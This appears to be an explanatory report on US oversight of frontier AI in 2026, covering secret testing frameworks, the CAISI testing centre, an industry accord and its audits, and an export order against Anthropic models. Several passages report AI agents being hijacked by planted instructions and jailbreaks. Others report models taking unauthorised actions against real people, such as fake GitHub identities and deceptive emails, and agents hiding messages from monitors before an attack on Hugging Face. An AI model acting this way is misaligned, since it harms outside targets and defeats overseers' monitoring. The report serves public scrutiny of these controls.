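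The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The order does not classify the framework, but the White House decided not to publish it. An official told Axios that the administration did not have to share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that the companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the framework, so some were relying largely on memory. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the White House had still not released it.

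Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Several of them said in an earlier Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". One person described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

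This description doesn't quite match the order, which defines a covered model by its cyber abilities and does not distinguish between closed and open models. An open model that could break into banks might cross the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework. This gap is a security concern because testing before release matters more for open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded their weights. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open models.

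Developers of open models disagree about whether the exemption helps them. It spares them a delay, which may help them catch up with the leaders. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported a fear that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Including open models in the scheme might not bring in Chinese developers either. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), a source said that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about this.

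During the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without specifying whose employees. Nolan took this to mean that the developer's staff might have to limit their use of the model. If so, the review would also reduce the risks of using an unreleased model inside the company, but would somewhat hinder the company's work. If the restriction applies only to government employees, it is an ordinary precaution against theft.

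Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This makes the results more accurate, because further training can change what a model can do and which requests it refuses. But the government then learns about problems late, when the company has already planned its launch and may have used the model internally for months.

Several officials will share the review. In September, companies still did not know exactly whom to approach or who would see their models. It was also unknown who the trusted partners were and whether they could include allied governments. The final version had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, despite the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

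The companies at the August meeting included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Nolan reported that the attendees agreed to the arrangement, and the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists the same six among the participants. xAI is not one of the six, although it has an agreement with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Agreeing to take part does not commit a company to submit every model, and the government has not published a list of the models it has received.

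Critics who usually disagree with each other objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of R Street, who favours light regulation, feared a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. The administration has a reasonable case for hiding the details of a cyber test, but its case seems weaker for hiding which office a company should contact or how officials choose trusted partners.

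### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The government's most experienced AI testers work at a centre inside NIST, the Commerce Department's institute for measurement and technical standards. Under Biden, the centre was called the AI Safety Institute and worked on tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards. Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

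Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the centre's core job of testing leading models stayed largely the same despite the name change. Lutnick also made the centre the industry's main government contact for testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five. CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models the public had never seen.

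Under these agreements, developers often provide a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to do so, and a criminal may later find a way around the refusal. Testing without safeguards lets the centre measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The centre would need a second test with the safeguards on to find out how well they work. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

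The agreements are voluntary and do not let CAISI block a release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported that Microsoft would work with government scientists to look for unexpected behaviour and develop shared datasets, which is closer to joint research than to an inspection.

### What a published evaluation looked like

In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

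The security tests produced larger differences. In one, testers gave each model an ordinary task to carry out as an agent and placed malicious instructions where the agent would find them. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running the American frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

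The testers also made openly malicious requests using a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

A company choosing a model could use these results, but they did not show whether DeepSeek was unusual among the world's open models, because the centre compared it only with American models. The low figure for the American models applied to one common jailbreak, so a determined attacker might do better with another. Outsiders could discuss these limits because the centre had published its methods along with its results.

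The evaluated models were also already public, so the centre did not need DeepSeek's permission to test them and had no trade secrets to protect. Reports on unreleased American models are harder to publish because they may reveal a company's plans or show attackers where a model is useful.

### Little money, and no permanent director

Congress allocates CAISI $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its total for 2026 at about $15 million, because it had also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Britain's AISI has roughly eight times CAISI's annual allocation, or almost six times its 2026 total, which implies a budget of $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

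The difference may affect the results. Transformer reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. This is only indirect evidence, because companies choose what to put in their system cards and some of the American findings may be secret. Transformer also reported that the centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

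The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, after four days as director. Officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had already moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

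Burns's removal may discourage other candidates. People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, so a government that wants expert testers has to deal with conflicts of interest. Burns was removed even though he had given up his shares to address his financial conflict.

### The end of publication

In June 2026 the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

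Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 30 June. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked for publication only "to the extent possible", which would allow dangerous details to be kept secret.

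Budd sent his letter to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, rather than to Lutnick, whose department runs the centre. They may have been the right people to write to. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a senior Commerce official said in October that Lutnick had invited the two White House officials to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. If so, the two advisers were already helping to run the office that tests AI companies' models, although they could not give orders to the companies themselves.

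### Reporting to the White House

CNA also reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. Cairncross lost his post the following month.

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 8 November 2026) said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The article did not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. This may be the same change that CNA described in October, or a looser arrangement that replaced it.

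Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. For example, if testers concluded that a model could help someone make a biological weapon just after the president had praised the company that built it, a tester who reports to the president's staff might feel pressure to soften the conclusion. An informal arrangement makes such pressure harder to detect, because there may be no written record of who asked for a change.

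Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its work has had little effect on decisions in the past. Transformer found that the centre was only marginally involved when the administration decided in June how to deal with Anthropic's newest models, although it appears to have tested one of them days before. Test results are of little use if decision-makers don't hear or understand them, and testers who can brief Kratsios directly have a better chance of being heard.

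The centre always had less independence than a court or the Federal Reserve, because it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will, and no statute protects its director or guarantees its reports. Its independence depended mostly on NIST's reputation for neutral measurement and on its practice of publishing its findings. The administration had ended publication months before the Associated Press learned of the new arrangement, so outsiders could no longer compare the centre's findings with what officials said about them.

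More money is uncertain because Congress sets the budget. A White House that valued the centre could ask for more, and a bill before the House would raise its funding to $20 million and establish it in law. Publishing its findings again, including ones that embarrassed a company or the president, would be a better sign of the centre's independence and would give critics less reason to worry about whom its staff report to.

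### What a cyber test does not cover

The NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability, so a model that could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus might score poorly on it. That model would then not be a covered frontier model under the order, however serious the biological risk. The August framework's reference to "national security risks" may be broad enough to include it, but nobody has published a definition.

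CAISI does test for biological and chemical dangers, so a developer with an agreement might still submit such a model. But those tests are harder to interpret. Testers can let a model attack a real computer program in an isolated network and see whether it succeeds, but they cannot let someone make a real biological weapon, so they have to use substitutes, such as asking the model difficult laboratory questions or comparing how well beginners do harmless experiments with and without its help. A high score is a warning, but it does not show that a beginner could complete every step of making a weapon.

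Loss of control is a separate problem, in which a model acts outside the limits its operators set, in ways they may be unable to stop. A cyber benchmark measures whether a model can break into a system when asked, so it doesn't show whether the model will do so unprompted.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent testing, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that has to book a flight. A tester might check only that the booking is correct, but the agent could have made a serious mistake on the way, which the tester would find only by looking at every step. In a hacking test, the equivalent would be an agent that completes its task by attacking a computer outside the test.

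Something similar happened in British tests in July. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reported that the models had created fake identities on the software site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain software. AISI stressed that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, and that it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. Its researchers still did not fully understand why the models had acted against real targets. They noticed the actions because they examined what the models did as well as whether the models finished their tasks.

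The NSA may examine its own tests just as closely, but the order requires only an assessment of cyber abilities. That requirement also applies only if a release is planned. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, so the 30-day period would never have begun for that model.

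## What have AI companies promised the White House, and who checks it?

The National Security Agency's test covers only hacking, and only models that a developer plans to release. On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real organisations, six technology companies made a broader promise to President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models during training as well as after release, and to have outsiders check that the monitoring worked. Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has since begun to follow up on the accord.

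### What the Accord contains

The Accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it, including the principle that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of its models (a model is aligned if it behaves as its developer intends). They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
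2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees this work, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

If a company's monitoring software misses an agent that has escaped its sandbox, the internal team should notice the failure. If the team doesn't, the auditor should, and the committee should make sure the company fixes it. Banks use a similar arrangement because the people who run a system are often bad at spotting its faults.

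The first layer applies to models that the June testing order left out. A promise to monitor models during training would probably have covered the OpenAI prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

The Accord is weaker on disclosure than the 2023 commitments. None of its four layers commits a company to publish anything or send anything to the government.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says this could expose them to lawsuits. Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can break antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to "pace" development. Trump's signature on the Accord would not necessarily protect them, as the 1940 oil case shows.

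### Who signed, and how far it binds them

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also named several people who attended the White House meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir.

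xAI has signed the Accord, though it never signed the 2023 commitments. Three companies that signed in 2023, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, have not signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon train large models of their own, so their absence matters more than Palantir's.

The Accord also refers to more companies than have joined it, because its language covers every company that is "training and deploying frontier models". A hospital or bank that builds a service on OpenAI's model, for example, has made no commitment under the Accord. Crowell & Moring pointed out that few companies train such models but many deploy them, and that it remains to be seen whether those others will adopt the Accord.

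The Accord is not legally binding, so a signatory that ignores it breaks no law by doing so and owes no fine. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The companies accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into laws or regulations as the technology evolves, and they promised to carry them out whether or not the law requires it.

A company that broke its promise might still have to answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for deceiving customers. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date would be easier to test than the mostly vague commitments of 2023.

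### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee AI. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which may have grown out of that idea. Jay Clayton chairs it.

His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that the members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

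The task force has no statutory basis, so it has no legal powers of its own over companies, but several of its members run bodies that do. Ferguson's agency is investigating some of the signatories, and Michael's department was still blacklisting Anthropic in September. An executive would probably take a friendly request from this group more seriously than the same request from an adviser with no agency.

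Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump told the group to report to him and to Susie Wiles, then his chief of staff. Stephen Miller has since replaced Wiles and presumably now receives the group's reports too. Clayton can therefore report directly to Trump, but Miller can influence which findings get the president's attention.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Officials told the Journal that it would leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI risks. Under the charter, the task force is to review the dangers AI poses to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, and to consider civil liberties and the drawbacks of too much regulation.

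The charter also addresses companies that don't disclose incidents. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reported that the group will review how companies now report breaches and hacks, and will recommend a stronger federal response "under existing authorities". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the group will also examine whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards.

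These two tasks may conflict. A lasting duty to report would normally need a new statute. The most likely existing authority is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to impose the reporting duty that Trump ended. Recommending its use again would be legally simple but politically awkward.

The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. The report is due on 12 February 2027 if the period began when the charter was adopted, or on 1 February if it began with Trump's announcement. The group's work can continue beyond the 120 days, or an agency can take over its functions. A transfer could matter because an agency would have permanent staff and perhaps legal powers.

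At the October meeting, the task force also asked PCAST, the president's council of outside advisers, to study AI risks. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's three parts: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes; and model control and accountability.

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), PCAST can have up to 24 members from industry, universities and government. Two of them, Zuckerberg and Huang, signed the Accord. Unless they step aside from the third part of the study, they will be advising the president on how to hold their own companies accountable. The council could still use their inside knowledge by taking evidence from them without letting them write the conclusions. The administration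 postponed a PCAST meeting in November, and it is unclear whether that has delayed the study.

### The deadlines of December

The day after the first meeting, Clayton told CNBC that the group had set out "a protocol and path" for making sure that companies implement the Accord, as quoted in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The task force met again on 12 November, but the companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when its leaders met representatives of all six signatories. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reported that this meeting set deadlines for four central goals of a "nonbinding accord".

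CNA quoted the White House's statement on the meeting. The table splits the goals into individual steps because the companies committed more firmly to some than to others.

| Step | Deadline | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Agreed, but covers only the announcement |
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
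| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | "Committed" |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | Companies "will aim" to do so |

These dates are a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no timetable. Anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to prove that a company broke a promise to "aim" to hold a committee meeting.

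The order of the steps is a little odd. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. The board committee may meet on or before the day those standards are due, and it could easily first review compliance before the auditor has finished any work. The task force's report is due 12 days after the last deadline. Unless the task force takes more time, it will mostly be able to tell Trump which arrangements companies have made, and very little about whether they work.

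The hurry may be justified, because an auditor who starts early can help a company work out what its standards should cover. But an auditor who helps design the controls is less independent when judging them.

The December meeting also dealt with the worry that AI might undermine the cryptography that protects bank transfers and private messages. The task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may be correct, but the companies' agreement adds little independent support for it, because those that made the discoveries have an interest in reassuring the public.

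### One auditor, from the company to the task force

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the testing example, has signed the Accord and hires an auditor in December. In March the auditor discovers that Alder's monitoring software cannot detect messages that AI agents leave for one another in an internal store of software. This finding is serious because OpenAI's agents used a similar hiding place in the months before the Hugging Face attack.

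Alder presumably chose the auditor itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The Accord requires the auditor to be independent, but the published text does not define the word. Alder might also pay the auditor's firm for other work, or drop the firm after an unwelcome report. A company can influence an audit even without paying the auditor. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI still decided which week METR would examine.

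The standard is the weakest part of the arrangement. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but Alder decides what they are intended to do. If Alder designed its software to watch only internet traffic, an auditor who applied those words strictly could give Alder a clean result even though the software misses the messages.

The December statement gave the auditor a broader task, to "monitor model safety", which would let it criticise the design of the controls. Alder's contract with the auditor will probably determine which version applies. Alder's minimum internal standards may help if they require it to monitor the store, but "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. The companies plan to discuss common standards, which could eventually settle the matter for all of them.

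The auditor reports to Alder's board committee, which is supposed to make sure that Alder fixes the problem. The committee's strength depends on who sits on it. For example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so a Meta director who opposed him could lose her seat at the next election. Directors may also lack the information they need. They may meet only a few times a year, and they have less contact with the engineers than the leaders of OpenAI's July investigation, who still missed the early warning signs.

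If the committee reads the report and does nothing, the Accord imposes no penalty, and it does not require Alder to stop training or delay a release while the fault remains. Shareholders might be able to sue, however. Delaware law, which governs the many large American companies incorporated there, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the risks most central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker who had set up no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people. These cases are hard to win, but an auditor's written warning would be useful evidence, and lawyers will tell directors this.

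The White House's role in this process is the least clear. The committee reviews whether Alder has complied with the Accord, but the Accord does not commit Alder to showing the task force that review or the auditor's report. Clayton can ask for both, and if he gets them and dislikes what he reads, he can complain, tell the president or pass the matter to an agency.

In the table, "open" means that neither the published text of the Accord nor the reported December deadlines settle the point. A company may have settled some of these points in its own contracts or policies.

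| Checker | Who picks it? | What standard applies? | Who sees the result? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Alder | Controls work "as intended"; minimum internal standards from 31 January | Board committee | The team makes sure that Alder fixes the problem; no time limit |
| External auditor | Presumably Alder; test of independence open | Controls work "as intended"; method open | Board committee; anyone else open | The committee makes sure that Alder fixes the problem; any pause or delay open |
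| Board committee | Alder's board; test of independence open | Compliance with the Accord; details open | Open | Open |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Open | President and chief of staff, if the group reports on it | Open |

Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces a stricter system for auditing company accounts. Companies on American stock exchanges also choose and pay their auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires independent directors to make the choice. The auditors follow common standards and publish their opinion, and a body created by Congress inspects the audit firms and can punish them. The SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions under Clayton, according to his official biography, cited in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The Accord copies the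 auditor and the committee from this system, but not the common standards, the published opinion or the inspections.

State law may fill some of the gaps. Crowell & Moring compared the auditor clause to new California legislation that creates a process for validating AI auditors, and noted that Illinois requires safety audits. If Alder hired an auditor that California had validated, outsiders would have at least one reason to trust the choice.

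### An intelligence chief in charge

Putting Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge has practical advantages. He can see classified reports about foreign attempts to steal a company's model weights and warn executives who have security clearances. He also has experience of corporate law and cybersecurity from private practice. He is not an AI researcher, so he will depend on others to explain what an auditor's findings mean.

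However, Clayton cannot use the intelligence agencies to find out what a developer leaves out. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, treats an American corporation as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may collect information about United States persons only for purposes listed in the order and under procedures the attorney general has approved. Inside the United States, agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence to learn about an American company's domestic activities.

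Congress has added limits that a president cannot remove alone. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs a court order to tap the communications of a company in the United States for intelligence purposes, and must show probable cause that the company is a foreign power or its agent. Alder's careless monitoring would fall far short of that standard. Another statute bars the Director of National Intelligence from directing such surveillance unless a law or an executive order authorizes him to. The Central Intelligence Agency has no police or subpoena powers and no internal security functions.

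Companies can still volunteer information. Reagan's order allows agencies to collect information with the consent of the person concerned, so Alder may give Clayton its audit report. Under the law, Clayton therefore depends on companies' cooperation about as much as other White House advisers do.

Companies may hesitate to call Clayton for a different reason, which is that his two jobs can conflict. Suppose Alder's model finds a flaw in software used around the world. As acting National Cyber Director, Clayton should want the maker to fix it quickly, but the agencies he leads as intelligence chief may want to keep it secret and use it to spy on foreign governments. The government has a formal process for weighing those interests, but Alder can't be sure of the outcome when deciding whether to call him. Alder's foreign customers may also wonder what else it shares with the head of American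 intelligence.

Clayton could ease these worries by publishing rules for handling the information he receives as head of the task force, including who may see it and whether intelligence agencies may use it. The companies would then know which of his jobs he was doing when they spoke to him.

### The argument over self-policing

Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reported that Trump defended the Accord by saying he saw "tremendous self-policing" and that companies understood they had to do it. He has also said that the United States should not "stifle" AI with restrictions. Clayton made a security argument, telling the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind adversaries would increase the dangers, including ones nobody has identified yet. He expects safeguards to develop through dialogue, as they have in other industries, and cited how the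 SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk.

Supporters of this approach have reasons beyond a dislike of regulation. The companies have the models, the records and most of the people who understand them. They can also act quickly. If they meet the December deadline, they will have hired auditors within 93 days of signing. Congress rarely passes a law that fast, and a law that fixed a testing method now might be out of date within a year. Zuckerberg said that the controls and audits should give people more confidence in the technology. A company may also be more open with its auditor if it invited the scrutiny than if it expects a fine.

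Clayton's examples support his critics' case at least as much as his own, though. The SEC and the Federal Reserve talk constantly with the firms they supervise, but they can also examine those firms, give them orders and punish them, and bankers know this when they talk to regulators.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, saw the Accord as a sign that the United States will continue to let major developers regulate themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms more sharply as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

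Two House Democrats also criticised the task force. Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or turn out to be a public-relations exercise. Trahan's objection is harder to answer, because a president can dissolve a task force as easily as he created it. Whether Gottheimer's doubts are justified depends on what the companies do next.

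Defenders of the Accord can reply that critics are comparing it with a law that does not exist. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring said shares many of the Accord's principles, including outside evaluation and strong internal risk management. The Accord could make that bill easier to pass, since companies that already have auditors and board committees would have less reason to oppose a law requiring them. It could also give Congress an excuse to wait, a danger Axios noted with the 2023 commitments.

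The companies could settle part of the argument in January by naming their auditors and publishing the terms on which they hired them. Outsiders could then check whether the auditors are independent and whether they are allowed to criticise the design of the controls or only to confirm that the controls are running.

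## What can the White House do when it objects to a company's conduct?

Clayton would need an agency with a suitable statute to punish a company that ignored the Accord or to give it orders. In 2026 two departments used such statutes against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon excluded the company from military work because Anthropic would not drop two restrictions on military use of its models. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models because officials thought users could get around the models' safeguards. That summer the White House also asked developers to limit who received new models, apparently without a formal order.

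### Why two models went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against uses such as hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, only to a limited group.

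Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Lutnick ordered the company not to give two of its AI models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence from his department, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. He threatened civil and criminal penalties. Under export law, wilfully breaking such an order carries up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane.

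Lutnick's order did not cover American users, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably tell its users' nationalities. A user in Ohio might be a Canadian citizen, and an American company might have built Fable 5 into software that its staff in India also use. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control specialist at the University of California, complained that it stopped even "Canadians and Brits" at the company from doing research, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026).

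Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers could move their work to an older one. Greenberg Traurig warned that some customers might not know they needed to move, because their software switched to the latest model automatically. There is no public estimate of what the shutdown cost Anthropic or its customers.

### Who raised the alarm?

The letter and its main terms are well documented, since Bloomberg published a copy and both sides have discussed it. The reasons for it are less certain, because Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak for Fable 5.

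Several news organisations traced the warning to Amazon. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns with senior officials that week. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) identified Amazon as the "trusted partner" that officials said had found the jailbreak. Amazon did not confirm that it had spoken to the government about Anthropic's models. On 19 June, Trump said "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in, as quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat* (2026). He did not name the company, but Amazon fits the description because it is a major investor in Anthropic and trains its own models.

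Amazon may not have been trying to hurt a rival. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which retells a Politico report, cited a person familiar with the discussions who said Jassy was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Amazon also had a financial reason to want Anthropic's product to succeed. But officials relied on a warning from a company with conflicting interests, so they had good reason to test the jailbreak themselves before acting.

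Politico reported that Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, met Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent within about a day of Jassy's warning. They spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls with officials including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick, and argued that they had misunderstood the problem. David Sacks, the former AI czar, wrote the next day that the administration had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

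So White House officials made the request, and the commerce secretary issued the order once Amodei had turned it down.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it gave users a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said it essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

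Either account could be right, because a trick that first reveals minor flaws might later reveal serious ones. More testing could have shown which was right, but officials allowed little time for it.

### How export law reaches an online service

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and related regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. The department normally publishes a rule listing what needs a licence and for which countries. It can skip that step by sending a single company an is-informed letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence.

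Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was new in its breadth, covering every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

The department's "deemed export" rule lets it restrict what companies share with foreign staff. Under the rule, a company that shares controlled technology or source code with a foreigner in the United States has legally exported it to the country the foreigner comes from. If Anthropic gave a controlled file to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, that would count as an export to Canada. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents.

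It is harder to apply export law to an ordinary customer who types a question into a website. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who supported Anthropic in its separate case against the Pentagon, nevertheless thought that the order had a plausible legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered what the department might be controlling:

- The model's weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect the company's foreign engineers, not its customers.
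- Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary for a cyberattack. This would justify restricting dangerous answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work.
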